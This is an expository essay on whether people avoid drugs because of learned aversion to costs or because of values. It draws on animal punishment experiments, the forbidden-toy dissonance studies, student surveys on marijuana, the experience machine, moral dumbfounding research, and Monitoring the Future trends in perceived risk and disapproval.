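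*Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* (Marchant, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments with a later design that shows more clearly what the rats learn. Rats first learned to press a lever for alcohol or cocaine in chamber A. They then moved to chamber B, where pressing still delivered the drug but sometimes also brought a shock to the feet, and they pressed far less. When the researchers tested them in both chambers with no drug and no shocks, the rats pressed much more in A than in B.

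The rats went back to seeking alcohol or cocaine as soon as they were in a chamber where pressing had never brought a shock, so the shocks had not put them off the drug in general. But the current cost cannot fully explain their avoidance, because they still held back in B during the test, when the shocks were off in both chambers. They had learned that pressing was dangerous in B. A man who gives up cocaine while he works for a company that tests for it, and starts again when he changes jobs, may have learned something similar.

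To reduce drug use, the shocks also had to result from the rat's own actions. In one experiment covered by Marchant and colleagues, rats received shocks at random times in chamber B, regardless of what they did, and drank as much alcohol as before. In another, rats were paired, and when one rat's presses for cocaine brought shocks, its partner was shocked at the same moments. Only the rat whose presses caused the shocks cut down on cocaine. Rats seem to learn quickly which actions cause shocks. When one of two levers started giving shocks, rats at first froze at the sight of either. In later sessions they froze less, avoided the lever that gave shocks and pressed the other one more.

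Desire for a drug can persist, or even grow, during abstinence caused by a cost. *Role of ventral subiculum neuronal ensembles in incubation of oxycodone craving* used rats that had taken the opioid oxycodone for 14 days. An electrified barrier that they could have crossed then kept them from the drug for about two weeks. Researchers measure craving in such studies by how hard a rat works for the drug when none is delivered, and in this model craving is higher after the two weeks than on the first day. The rats' abstinence is cost-based on the definitions used here, because they still want the drug while they avoid it.

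All of these rats had taken the drug before anyone punished them for it, which limits what the experiments can show about people who have never tried it. A rat in chamber B has to overcome a strong attraction that it learned in chamber A, while most people who avoid cocaine never had the chance to learn one. A cost that only suppresses drug-taking in an experienced user might give a newcomer a lasting dislike, but these experiments do not test that.

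### Learning from other people's suffering

Anyone who has never taken a drug must have learned any aversion to it secondhand, as Anna may have from her cousin. Krypotos and colleagues point out that this kind of learning must be common, because an animal that could learn about dangers only by experiencing them would often die the first time.

In *Learned Fear of "Unseen" Faces After Pavlovian, Observational, and Instructed Fear*, Olsson and Phelps (2004) compared three ways of learning to fear a face. One group of volunteers saw photographs of faces and received a shock with one of them. A second group watched a film of another person receiving the shocks, and a third was told which face would bring a shock. The researchers then measured tiny changes in sweating, a sign of emotional arousal. All three groups reacted more strongly to the face linked to the shock.

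When the faces flashed up too briefly to be seen consciously, people who had felt the shocks or watched someone else get them still reacted, but people who had only been told about them did not. So seeing someone suffer may leave a more automatic fear than a warning does. If this carries over to drugs, a person who watched cocaine harm a cousin might flinch at the sight of it, while someone who read about the same harms in a leaflet would have to recall them first.

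Fear learned by watching others can also last. Susan Mineka, Michael Cook and colleagues (1984) let young laboratory-raised monkeys, which had no fear of snakes, watch wild-raised monkeys react to them with terror. Most of the young monkeys became afraid too, and they were still afraid three months later. But in Cook and Mineka's later experiments, monkeys did not learn to fear flowers from films edited to show another monkey panicking at them. Watching works better for some objects than others, and it is unclear how readily people learn to fear drugs this way.

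Warnings can change what people do as well as how much they sweat. In *Safe From Harm*, volunteers learned that a coloured circle meant a shock was coming and that pressing the right key would cancel it. Some found the key by trial and error. Others were told which key to press when they saw a new circle that had never come with a shock, and they pressed it about as reliably as the first group did for the circle they knew from experience. The instructed volunteers had felt shocks from another circle, though, so they knew what they were being warned about, unlike a teenager who hears about withdrawal without having felt it.

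People also extend an aversion to things that only share a label. Krypotos and colleagues describe an experiment in which Augustson and Dougher taught volunteers to sort eight arbitrary symbols into two groups of four. One symbol from the first group then came with shocks, and the volunteers learned to press a button to avoid them. The volunteers also pressed the button for other symbols in that group, which had never come with a shock, and did so more than for the matching symbols in the second group. The word "drugs" may have a similar effect. A child who learns that heroin kills people and that LSD is also a drug may come to avoid both, although their dangers are very different.

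### The forbidden toy

In the studies so far, a stronger or longer cost tended to produce more avoidance, but in experiments on children and toys, a mild threat reduced liking more than a severe one. Aronson and Carlsmith (1963), in *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, asked 22 children aged about four to rank five toys. The experimenter put each child's second favourite on a table and told the child not to play with it. In the mild version, he said he would be annoyed if the child disobeyed. In the severe version, he said he would be very angry, take all his toys away and never come back. He left the child alone with the toys for ten minutes. Each child went through both versions, about six weeks apart.

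None of the children touched the forbidden toy, so both threats worked completely. Afterwards the children ranked the toys again.

| Threat | Liked the toy more | No change | Liked the toy less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Severe | 14 | 8 | 0 |

Aronson and Carlsmith explained the difference by *cognitive dissonance*, Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort of holding two conflicting thoughts. A child who wants a toy but isn't playing with it needs a reason. A severe threat is reason enough, so the child can go on wanting the toy. A child who was only mildly threatened has too little reason, and can add one by deciding that the toy isn't so good after all.

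The table supports a weaker claim than people often take from it. After the mild threat, nearly half of the children liked the toy as much as before, and some liked it more. When the experimenter took the toy away without a threat, children tended to like it more, and none liked it less. So the severe threat may have had no effect on liking beyond that of losing the toy, while the mild threat offset the usual tendency to like something more when it is out of reach.

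In *Long-Term Behavioral Effects of Cognitive Dissonance*, Freedman (1965) forbade primary-school boys to play with an expensive battery-powered robot, again with a mild or a severe threat, and left them alone with it. Several weeks later, a different experimenter brought each boy back to the room for an unrelated task and let him play with whatever he liked. Most of the severely threatened boys now played with the robot, but only about a third of the mildly threatened ones did.

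Freedman also ran the experiment with the adult staying in the room during the first session. The severity of the threat then made no clear difference to what the boys did weeks later. This suggests that a mild threat was not enough by itself, and that the boys also had to resist the robot while they thought they could get away with touching it.

Later experiments repeated the result but cast doubt on the explanation. Zanna, Lepper and Abelson (1973) replicated it in nursery-school children, and found that reminding mildly threatened children of the threat made them like the toy even less. Daryl Bem had argued that the result can occur without discomfort, because people often infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. A boy who sees himself ignoring a robot for no strong reason may conclude that he doesn't much want it. He might also conclude that he is the kind of boy who follows rules.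 Lepper (1973) found some support for this second possibility. Weeks after resisting a toy under a mild threat, children cheated less at an unrelated game than children who had faced a severe threat.

This last result matters for drug avoidance because a child who comes to see himself as honest has acquired something closer to a value than a learned aversion to one toy is.

A recent test did not support a prediction of dissonance theory. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) had 39 laboratories repeat a classic experiment in which students write essays against their own opinions. According to the theory, students who feel free to refuse should change their opinions more, because they have less excuse for what they wrote. Among almost 4,900 participants, the freedom to refuse made no reliable difference. The experiment did not involve threats or toys, so it doesn't overturn the toy results,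 but it weakens the case for their standard explanation. The original toy experiments were also small by current standards.

Another difficulty is that every child in these experiments wanted the toy, whereas most people are not drawn to cocaine. Wilson and Lassiter (1982), by contrast, forbade children to play with a toy they found dull, and a strong threat made them more likely to play with it later. The children may have reasoned that nobody would forbid something so firmly unless it was worth having. A severe drug law could conceivably make cocaine more interesting to some people who are not drawn to it.

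### What makes an aversion last

In the worked example, aversion always moved towards the size of the cost, but experiments suggest that size is only one factor. Solomon reviewed studies in which shocks of 0.1 to 4 milliamperes had effects ranging from slight arousal to complete and permanent suppression. Severity mattered in those studies, but other conditions could make a weak punishment effective or a strong one useless. Church (1963), in *The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior*, found that a shock could even strengthen the behaviour it followed, although shocks suppressed a behaviour more when they depended on it.

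Timing is one of these conditions. If a cat was shocked while eating, it became afraid of the food, and a few repetitions could lead it to starve itself. If the shock came first and signalled that food was available, the cat learned to start eating within five seconds. The hunger, food and shock were the same in both cases. Animals also got used to punishments that increased gradually, which worked less well than ones that were severe from the start.

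Having a good alternative may matter even more. Whiting and Mowrer taught rats one route to food and then punished them for using it. Once the rats had stopped, the experimenters opened a second route, and the rats never went back to the first. Solomon reported that a very mild punishment could have lasting effects when the animal had an alternative. In his laboratory, puppies got a swat with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and a reward for eating pellets. When later given only horsemeat, they starved rather than eat it, although Solomon called these observations preliminary. In many experiments where punishment had only a brief effect, the animal had no other way to get food, so it had to risk punishment or go hungry.

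The costs of drugs differ on these points. Vomiting follows a drink within hours, while liver disease takes decades. Most drug use never leads to an arrest, and when it does, the arrest may come long after the pleasure. The threat of prison could therefore deter people effectively without making them dislike the drug much. People also differ in the alternatives they have. Anna has friends, music and a job she likes, and even a mild warning at fifteen might have turned her away from cocaine for good. The same warning may leave no lasting aversion in someone whose only available relief is the drug.

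## What people say about why they abstain

Since the 1970s, researchers have collected American students' reasons for avoiding drugs. Most of this work is about marijuana, which people view differently from hard drugs. In 2019, 34% of 12th graders disapproved of trying marijuana once or twice, compared with 89% for cocaine and 96% for heroin, according to Monitoring the Future. But marijuana has an advantage for research because enough students use it that researchers can compare their answers with those of abstainers.

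### Reasons for not using marijuana

Terry-McElrath, O'Malley and Johnston (2008), in *Saying No to Marijuana*, analysed surveys of 82,106 high school seniors from 1977 to 2005. Among students who said they would not use marijuana in the coming year, the most common reasons were physical damage, psychological damage and not wanting to get high, each cited by more than 60%. Fewer than 25% cited expense, the chance of a bad trip, or not being able to get the drug.

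Students could give several reasons, so the same student can be counted in more than one of these percentages. A student who worried about her lungs, had religious objections and found the idea of being high unappealing could report all three, but her answers would not show which reason was enough to stop her.

The reasons are also hard to sort. *Passing on Pot* (Martz and colleagues, 2018) reported five more reasons that seniors gave for not intending to use marijuana. The table shows where each of the eleven seems to belong and why it might belong elsewhere.

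| Reason | Seems to be | But possibly |
|---|---|---|
| Physical damage | A cost | The student sees care of the body as a religious duty |
| Psychological damage | A cost | Keeping a clear head matters to the student in itself |
| Becoming addicted | A cost | The student objects on principle to depending on anything |
| Expense | A cost | The drug has too little appeal to be worth paying for |
| A bad trip | A cost | The student just doesn't expect to enjoy it |
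| Not available | A cost | The student has never had an offer to refuse |
| Against the student's beliefs | A value | The student fears how a religious family would react |
| Not wanting to get high | Lack of desire | Staying sober is a principle |
| Not enjoying it | Lack of desire | One bad experience produced a learned aversion |
| Not liking people who use it | Unclear | Moral disapproval, or fear of being taken for one of them |
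| Having no friends who use it | Unclear | Few offers, fear of losing friends, or friends chosen for their values |

"Not wanting to get high" is the most troublesome answer because so many students gave it. A student who finds getting high dull could give this reason, and so could one whose church values sobriety. A survey that only records reasons does not distinguish these two students, but the fifty-dollar offer that might tempt an uninterested Anna would.

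The cost-based explanation looks more secure for the costs near the top of the table. For example, a student who avoids marijuana only because of lung damage would presumably use a form that didn't harm the lungs.

Some students used marijuana despite having a reason to avoid it. Terry-McElrath and colleagues also found that half of the seniors who had used it in the past year thought they should stop or cut down.

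### Which reasons predict abstinence

A stated reason is more convincing if the people who give it go on to abstain. Martz and colleagues followed 3,044 seniors for a year, controlling for their backgrounds and other risk factors for drug use. Those who had never used marijuana were more likely to still be abstaining a year later if they said that they were concerned about addiction, that marijuana was against their beliefs, that they didn't like people who used it, or that they had no friends who used it. Among those who had already tried it, not enjoying it was a significant predictor of abstaining.

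The four reasons do not favour either explanation. Concern about addiction is about a cost, and a conflict with one's beliefs is about a value. Disliking marijuana users could come from a moral objection or from having watched a brother who used it drop out of school. A student whose friends don't use marijuana gets fewer offers and may lose friends by accepting one. But she may also have chosen those friends because they share her values, so her answer is subject to Manski's reflection problem.

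Physical and psychological damage are not among the four reasons, although they were among the most common in the larger study. This may be because health classes teach nearly everyone to mention damage, including students who will soon change their minds. A reason that future users and future abstainers cite equally often cannot predict who will abstain, even if both groups are sincere.

*Attitudes of Patients with Non-Psychotic Mental Disorders Towards Cannabis After Its Legalization* (2026) compared patients who had used cannabis in the past year with the roughly three quarters who had not. Both groups cited harm to mental health more often than any other reason for not using it, at rates that did not differ significantly. Nearly one in four abstainers cited fear of addiction, but very few users did.

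The patients also rated a list of concerns on a seven-point scale. Abstainers and users differed by 1.5 points or more on items about keeping their distance from cannabis and its users and about rejecting drugs in general. They differed by only 0.6 points on fear of a police investigation, and that difference could have been chance.

A learned aversion that had spread from one drug to everything called a drug would produce the same answers as a value-based objection, even though rejecting drugs in general sounds more like a conviction than a calculation. The patients also reported their attitudes and their drug use at the same time, so some of them may have come to look down on users because they didn't use drugs themselves. Martz and colleagues' study is less open to this objection, since the students gave their reasons a year before the outcome was measured. But the students who had never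 used marijuana had already been abstaining all their lives when they gave their reasons, so abstaining may have shaped those reasons too.

### The "if it were legal" question

For many years, Monitoring the Future also asked seniors what they would do if marijuana were legal to buy and use. This hypothetical question removes one external cost, the threat of punishment, but leaves illness, addiction and most of the stigma in place.

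In a study of 6,116 high school seniors who had never used marijuana, Palamar and colleagues (2014) found that 10% said they would try it if it were legal. Many of these students were religious or had friends who disapproved of marijuana, both of which usually predict that a teenager will abstain. Palamar and colleagues took this to mean that many adolescents avoid marijuana only because it is illegal.

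People who say they would try marijuana if it were legal may not be abstaining only because of the law. Suppose marijuana would give a religious student a pleasure worth 3, and the law and her faith each deter her by 2. She abstains because the total deterrent of 4 is more than 3. She would try marijuana if it became legal, as she tells the researchers, but she would also try it if she lost her faith and the law stayed the same. Because she needs both deterrents to keep abstaining, it is just as accurate to say that she avoids marijuana because of her religion as because of the law.

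Asking people whether they would try marijuana if it were legal can also hide the effect of the law. If a woman's faith and the law were each enough to stop her, she would say she wouldn't use it even if it were legal. The 90% of never-users who did not say they would try it may therefore include people whom the law would deter if their other reasons disappeared.

Legalisation would also change more than the risk of arrest. Marijuana would become easier to buy, and people who think it is wrong to break the law would lose an objection based on values rather than fear of punishment. Legalisation may also affect what students believe about the drug. Richard Miech and colleagues, in comments on the 2017 survey quoted by Medical Xpress (2018), suggested that students may see it as a sign that marijuana is "safe and state-sanctioned". A student who draws that conclusion is responding to a lower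 perceived risk to her health, even though she answered a question about the law.

*12th Graders and Attitudes Toward Legalizing Marijuana*, from Drug Policy Facts, quotes the 2015 answers from the survey's report. Those answers covered users as well as abstainers.

| If marijuana were legal to buy and use | Share of 12th graders, 2015 |
|---|---|
| Would not use it | 53% |
| Would try it | 13% |
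| Would use it as often as now | 14% |
| Would use it more often | 9% |
| Would use it less often | 1% |
| Don't know | 11% |

The students in the top two rows were presumably not using marijuana at the time. They make up 66% of the class, and the 13% who said they would try it are about a fifth of that group. If all the undecided students were also non-users, the proportion would be between 17% and 31%, depending on what they decided. These figures are higher than Palamar and colleagues' 10%, perhaps because that study counted only students who had never used marijuana, while some of those who answered "try it" in 2015 may have used it before. In both cases, most abstainers expected to keep abstaining without the law.

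Only 1% of the students thought they would use marijuana less if it were legal. This means few of them felt that the law made the drug more tempting, the way the strong threat made the dull toy more tempting.

By 2017, the share of 12th graders who said they would try marijuana if it were legal had risen to 15.2%, and another 10.1% said they would use it more often. Both figures were the highest in the survey's history, according to the report as quoted in *New Study Finds One in Four 12th Graders More Likely to Use*, a page from Smart Approaches to Marijuana, which campaigns against legalisation. The share who would not use marijuana even if it were legal fell significantly.

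Monitoring the Future dropped the question in 2022 because so many states had changed their laws, according to Drug Policy Facts' *Attitudes Toward Legalization of Marijuana Among US 12th Graders*. That year, 51% of seniors favoured legalisation, after an almost steady rise since the mid-1980s, but by 2024 only 38% did. Fewer seniors might therefore say they would try marijuana now than in 2017, although a student can favour legalisation without wanting to take the drug.

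It is also unclear how well students can predict their own behaviour. *Navigating the Grey Zone* reviews a study of teenagers aged about 14 in which more non-users expressed interest in cannabis where it had become legal, but legalisation did not lead non-users to start using it. *The Impact of Recreational Cannabis Legalization on Cannabis Use and Associated Outcomes* reviews two American studies with conflicting results on whether legalisation changed young people's intentions. These laws legalised cannabis only for adults, so they did not remove the external cost that the survey had asked students to imagine was gone.

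### A pill with no costs

Philosophers have also asked people about pleasures that come without the usual costs. The best-known case is the experience machine, which Robert Nozick proposed in 1974. The machine can give a person any experience they want, such as writing a great poem or being loved, and they will not know that it isn't real. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in, and thought this would show that they care about more than how their lives feel.

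In surveys covered by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, most people turned down Nozick's machine: 84% of Weijers's participants (2014) and 71% of Hindriks and Douven's (2018), who read a shorter version of the scenario.

Hindriks and Douven also replaced the machine with a pill, and the share who chose pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. The pill is more like a drug than the machine is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to amphetamines or cocaine because it greatly changes how a person feels without changing what they see and hear. If we take the answers at face value, about half of the participants would use something like a perfect drug, and the other half have some objection that doesn't depend on its external costs.

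The encyclopedia warns against comparing the two percentages, because people who refuse the machine give up pleasure to stay in contact with reality, while those who refuse the pill do so to have feelings that fit their situation. The increase of 24 points therefore does not measure how much people care about reality. The pill result matters more for drug avoidance, and wanting one's feelings to fit the situation is a recognisable reason for refusing a drug. Anna might have this reason in mind when she says she wants to be someone who can enjoy an evening without cocaine.

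Some of those who refused may just have preferred to leave things as they were. De Brigard (2010) asked people to imagine they were already connected to an experience machine and could leave. Only 13% chose reality. The sample was small, but Weijers found a similar effect with a better design. His participants chose on behalf of a stranger who had already spent half her life in a machine, and 55% picked pleasure over reality.

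Like Nozick's original reader, someone who has never taken a drug is being asked whether to change how they already live. A fairer version of the pill question might ask people to imagine having taken the pill every morning since childhood and now being able to stop. People who would both refuse to start and choose to stop are more likely to be abstaining because of their values.

The people who accepted the pill are hard to interpret too. Stevenson (2018) argues in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* that people answer these cases by weighing what they would gain and lose, rather than by directly reporting what they value. Someone may value an unaltered mind and still take the pill because they value the pleasure more. Their avoidance of real drugs would count as cost-based, even though they also hold a value that weighs against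 drug use.

Philosophers have also encountered the confound between past rewards and present values. Silverstein (2000) argued that people who refuse Nozick's experience machine are still pursuing pleasure, because pleasure shaped all of their desires, including the desire for reality. His argument assumes that people are motivated only by pleasure, and the refusals are evidence against that. The encyclopedia describes a weaker version as plausible, in which people refuse partly because plugging in would be distressing at the time, even though Nozick told them to ignore this. Carla might likewise refuse a harmless pill because her aversion would make swallowing it unpleasant, whatever she thought of the pleasure afterwards.

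### Not believing that an act is harmless

These thought experiments work only if people accept what they are told. Weijers found that 34% of those who refused the experience machine gave reasons that ignored the set-up, such as a worry that the machine might break down. Not counting these refusals would reduce the share of all participants who refused from 84% to about 55%.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, studied this problem with a story about incest that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt made well known. An adult brother and sister have sex once while on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Haidt and colleagues (2000) read the story to 31 students and argued against each reason they gave for objecting. Only 20% said the act was all right at first, and only 32% did at the end. Many of the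 others admitted they couldn't explain why it was wrong.

Haidt and colleagues called this *moral dumbfounding*, which means sticking to a moral judgement without being able to support it. If they were right, people can hold on to a value even after every harm they can think of has been removed, and it would be easy to believe that someone would refuse drugs at the party where taking them has no external costs.

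Royzman and colleagues suspected that the students had never accepted that the act was harmless. They gave the story to 24 students and asked how believable its details were, from 0 to 100. The students gave an average of 83 to the idea that the siblings would keep their secret, but only 25 to the idea that the relationship would not suffer and 20 to the idea that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or the people close to them.

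The researchers then interviewed 28 other students, of whom 21 objected to the act. An interviewer told 19 of the objectors that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of the 19 changed their minds, but the average number of reasons objectors cited from a list of possible harms fell from about two to 0.28. By the end, 15 of the 21 had said that they had no strong reason and just felt that the act was wrong.

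On the last page of the booklet, the students answered whether they could believe the act would have no bad consequences. None of the 21 objectors could, so their views had not changed even though the interviewer had changed what they were willing to say. When the researchers pointed out the contradiction to 17 of them, all agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm.

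In a third study, 53 students gave their moral judgement and their beliefs about harm four weeks apart, so that one answer was less likely to influence the other. Students who did not believe that the relationship would be unharmed were much more likely to have objected. Disgust no longer predicted objections once the researchers controlled for this disbelief. Only one student objected despite believing that the act was harmless and that harmless acts are not wrong.

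Royzman and colleagues studied only a small group of undergraduates. Still, disbelief is likely to be a larger problem with cocaine, because most people have heard about its dangers since childhood. Royzman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read cases suggesting that taking risks makes someone a better, or worse, firefighter. Telling them afterwards that the evidence was worthless had little effect on their judgements. If false evidence from one session is that hard to set aside, a sentence in a questionnaire will probably not undo twenty years of warnings about cocaine. Anna might answer that she would refuse a perfectly safe version while still picturing her father's heart attack.

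A survey about drugs could copy the third study's method. Researchers would ask people whether they would take a harmless version of cocaine, then ask them several weeks later whether they could believe it was harmless. They would count a refusal as value-based only if the person could. This would exclude people whose real concern was external costs.

It might also remove some of the people with the strongest values. Royzman and colleagues accept that people may infer harm from wrongness, so that a student who is already sure incest is wrong expects the siblings to suffer for it. Someone with a firm moral objection to cocaine might likewise be unable to imagine it being harmless. Excluding that person would understate the importance of values, while counting everyone who refuses would overstate it.

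### What people know about their own reasons

People can also be sincere and wrong about why they do things. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described an experiment in which shoppers compared several identical pairs of stockings and said which was best. The shoppers tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. They explained their choice by qualities such as the knit, and nearly all denied that position could have mattered. Moral judgements may work similarly. Henderson (2024), in *Impact of Religiosity on Moral Dumbfounding*, summarises research suggesting that people often judge by intuition and find their reasons afterwards.

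A student who says that marijuana is against her beliefs may therefore be right about her beliefs but wrong that they stop her from using it. She is even less likely to know where those beliefs came from. In the debate about the experience machine, Hewitt (2009) argued that people cannot see the sources of such judgements, and may not find them even by thinking harder. Carla could truthfully tell an interviewer that she doesn't like the drug, but be unable to say that she would have used it if she had lived under the external cost for five years instead of ten.

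Some people know that their principles rest partly on consequences. In Royzman and colleagues' third study, 42% of the students said that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even when nobody gets hurt. When asked for a deeper reason, about 71% of these students mentioned bad consequences for people in general. A person could similarly refuse even a harmless line of cocaine because everyone is better off when people follow the rule against it. That person would still object if using cocaine had no bad consequences for them, but might not if drugs had never hurt anyone.

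Asking people is more useful for learning what they think of their aversions now, which records of their refusals would not show. The marijuana users who thought they should cut down were already judging their own desires in this way. Researchers could similarly ask abstainers whether, if drugs were safe, they would want to lose their reluctance to take them. As with Carla, the answer would help distinguish a value from a leftover fear, though it would not show how they came to hold the value.

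## How beliefs about harm and moral disapproval move together

Students who think marijuana is wrong usually think it is dangerous too, but surveys measure the two beliefs separately. *Perceived risk* is how much harm a person believes a drug does to its users, which fits the cost-based explanation. *Disapproval* is the judgement that using the drug is wrong, which fits the value-based one. Monitoring the Future has asked American 12th graders about both since the 1970s. Marijuana use has fallen and risen a great deal in that time, and both beliefs have changed along with it, so these trends don't show which belief is the better candidate for what makes people abstain.

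### What changed when marijuana use fell

In 1978, half of American 12th graders had used marijuana in the past year. The share fell to less than a quarter by 1992, rose to nearly 39% by 1997, and was 26% in 2025, according to Miech and colleagues.

In *Explaining the Recent Decline in Marijuana Use*, Bachman, Johnston and colleagues (1988) combined surveys of 11 graduating classes, from 1976 to 1986, to test two explanations for the first part of the fall. Teenagers might have become more conventional in general, or they might have changed their minds about marijuana in particular.

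Students who skipped school, went out most evenings or had little religious commitment were much more likely to use marijuana. Together with grades, politics, sex, income and hours of paid work, these factors accounted for 25% of the variation in how much students used. But they hardly changed over the decade, so they could not explain the decline in use. The share of seniors with the strongest religious commitment did fall, from 23% in 1980 to 17% in 1986, but that should have increased use.

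Views of marijuana changed far more. The first two rows of the table come from Bachman and colleagues, and the third from Miech and colleagues.

| 12th graders | 1978 | 1979 | 1980 | 1983 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See great risk in regular use | 37% | 44% | 53% | 66% | 75% |
| Strongly disapprove of regular use | 41% | 41% | 49% | 57% | 67% |
| Used marijuana in the past year | 50% | 51% | 48% | 42% | 39% |

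To see whether these views explained the decline, Bachman and colleagues added the average marijuana use of that year's whole class to each student's data. If something about the year mattered, this average would help to predict an individual student's use. It did a little, with a standardised coefficient of about 0.12 (0 would mean no relationship). Holding the lifestyle factors constant only reduced the coefficient to 0.105, but holding perceived risk constant took it to −0.04, and holding disapproval constant took it to −0.02. So students in 1978 and 1986 who had the same opinion of marijuana used about the same amount of it, but far fewer students in 1986 had a favourable opinion.

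Marijuana use rose again in the 1990s. Bachman, Johnston and O'Malley (1998), in *Explaining Recent Increases in Students' Marijuana Use*, analysed data from about 61,000 12th graders, 82,000 10th graders and 88,000 8th graders. Falling perceived risk and disapproval accounted for the increase in all three grades, and lifestyle again did not.

Religion helps to explain which students use marijuana, even though it can't explain why use was lower in 1986 than in 1978. On a scale from 1 (no use) to 7, average use fell from 3.9 in 1978 to 2.7 in 1986 among the least religious students, and from 1.8 to 1.4 among the most religious. Use among the most religious students couldn't have fallen as much, because it was already low. Still, this pattern is roughly what we would expect if many of them had a conviction that kept them from marijuana whatever they heard about its dangers, and if the other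 students were more responsive to the dangers.

### Why the surveys could not separate risk from disapproval

Bachman and colleagues could not tell whether perceived risk or disapproval was responsible for the decline, because no student answered questions about both. Each student randomly received one of five versions of the survey, with the risk questions in one version and the disapproval questions in another. The researchers therefore could not include both beliefs in the same analysis. Adjusting for either belief alone removed the trend, so either could have caused the decline while the other merely rose alongside it.

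About 1,000 seniors did answer both sets of questions in a special survey in 1979, and the correlation between their answers was 0.53. That is strong, but many students still saw great risk without disapproving much, or the reverse. Comparing those students with each other would probably separate the two beliefs better than comparing one year with another.

An analysis that includes both perceived risk and disapproval could still mislead. Bachman and colleagues think that perceived risk came first. In their account, students heard more credible reports about marijuana's effects and saw classmates who fitted the description of a "burnout". They came to see the drug as risky, then came to disapprove of it, and passed the disapproval on to their friends. If this is right, and students abstained only because they disapproved, an analysis that held disapproval constant would show no effect of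 perceived risk, even though perceived risk had led to the disapproval. Like Carla, these students would have learned an aversion from a cost, though most of them would have learned it secondhand.

The table gives this account some support. The share of seniors who saw great risk rose by seven points between 1978 and 1979, while strong disapproval did not rise until 1980. A one-year gap in one survey is weak evidence, and the share who did not disapprove at all had already begun to fall.

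The wording of the survey questions also makes beliefs about harm hard to separate from moral disapproval. Students rate how much people risk harming themselves "physically or in other ways", so a student who thinks marijuana corrupts a person's character can truthfully answer "great risk". And a student can disapprove of marijuana solely because it seems dangerous.

Question order can also unintentionally change people's answers about risk. Pérez-Romero, Barrio and colleagues (2023), in *Abrupt peaks in perceived risk of occasional drug use*, examined Spanish school surveys with a total of 188,921 students. The question about occasional use of each drug normally appeared directly above the one about regular use. In 2006, the questions about occasional use of every drug came first, and those about regular use were in a separate block. The share of students who thought that occasional heroin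 use would cause many problems rose to 75%, from no more than 40% in earlier years, then fell to between 51% and 58% once the old order returned. Under the old order, students had apparently rated occasional use as fairly safe because they were comparing it with regular use.

Cannabis use among the Spanish students barely changed between 2006 and 2008, even though the perceived risk of occasional use fell sharply in the survey. The fall may therefore reflect a problem with the measure rather than a real change in belief. The American trend was probably not a measurement error, since it continued for years and also appeared in disapproval. A sudden change in perceived risk in a single survey deserves more suspicion.

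### Whether beliefs change before behaviour

If perceived risk affects use, it should change first. Researchers at Monitoring the Future have called it a leading indicator for this reason. In a passage from their 2011 results, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Disapproval of Marijuana Use Among Youth in the US*, they note that perceived risk among 10th and 12th graders began to fall a year before use rose in the 1990s. It fell again from the mid-2000s, ahead of another increase.

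Using marijuana may also change beliefs about it, since someone who tries it and comes to no harm may decide it is safer than they had thought. *Association of cigarette and e-cigarette use with cannabis-related risk perceptions and intentions* describes a study by Salloum and colleagues that found effects in both directions, with stronger evidence that beliefs change use. Bachman and colleagues looked for an effect of use on beliefs in the trend and did not find one. Frequent users, occasional users and non-users had all become more likely to see marijuana as risky and to disapprove of it, so a fall in the number of users could not explain the change in attitudes.

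Perceived risk and drug use do not always move in opposite directions. *Risk and Protective Factors for Adolescent Drug Use*, a report from SAMHSA, the US government's agency for substance abuse and mental health, covers Americans aged 12 to 17. Between 1997 and 1999, the share who had used marijuana in the past month fell from 9.4% to 7.0%. The share who saw great risk in using it once a month also fell, from 30.9% to 29.0%.

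The drop in perceived risk was small enough to be due to chance, and SAMHSA points out that beliefs might affect use only after a delay. So this case is weak evidence against the idea that perceived risk matters. It is stronger evidence that perceived risk doesn't always explain the trend, because use fell by a quarter without any increase in perceived risk.

To work out what had changed, SAMHSA also compared young people's answers to 11 questions that were identical in both years, on matters such as religious belief, risk-taking, parents' support and how easy marijuana was to get. Changes in those answers accounted for only about 17% of the fall in past-year use. The rest came from changes in how closely the answers were linked to use. In 1997, for example, young people whom a drug seller had approached in the past month had 11 times the odds of using marijuana that others did, but by 1999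 they had about six times the odds. Something seems to have made a seller's approach matter less, but the survey did not measure what it was.

### Growing up among people who disapprove

Other people's disapproval might matter as well as a student's own, as it does to Anna when she thinks of her sister. Keyes, Schulenberg and colleagues (2011), in *The social norms of birth cohorts and adolescent marijuana use*, tested this with Monitoring the Future data on 986,003 students surveyed between 1976 and 2007. They grouped students by year of birth into *birth cohorts* and calculated the share of each cohort that disapproved of occasional marijuana use. That share ranged from 44% for students born in 1959 to 88% for those born in 1993.

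Students in less disapproving cohorts were more likely to use marijuana, even compared with students in other cohorts who held the same opinion of it. Keyes and colleagues also controlled for how many of a student's friends used marijuana, how easy the student thought it was to get, and the student's age, sex, race and parents' education. The odds of use were 3.53 times as high in the least disapproving cohorts as in the most disapproving ones. If 20% of students in the most disapproving cohorts used marijuana, this would mean that about 47% of similar students in the least disapproving cohorts did.

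Stigma is the most obvious explanation. A student who sees nothing wrong with marijuana may still avoid it if nearly everyone her age would think less of her for using it.

But the result could also come from values that the survey failed to capture. Students rated their own opinion with one of three answers: don't disapprove, disapprove or strongly disapprove. The middle answer covers a wide range of feeling, and some students choose carelessly. Suppose a student born in 1959 and one born in 1993 both chose "disapprove". Since most people born in 1993 disapproved and most people born in 1959 did not, the younger student probably held the view more firmly. Cohort disapproval would then predict drug use even if no student cared what other people thought.

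Availability is a third possibility. Keyes and colleagues controlled for how easy students thought it would be to get marijuana, but students who have never tried to buy any can only guess how easy it is. In a cohort where few people use marijuana, fewer classmates have some to share, and a student may never be at a party where people pass it around.

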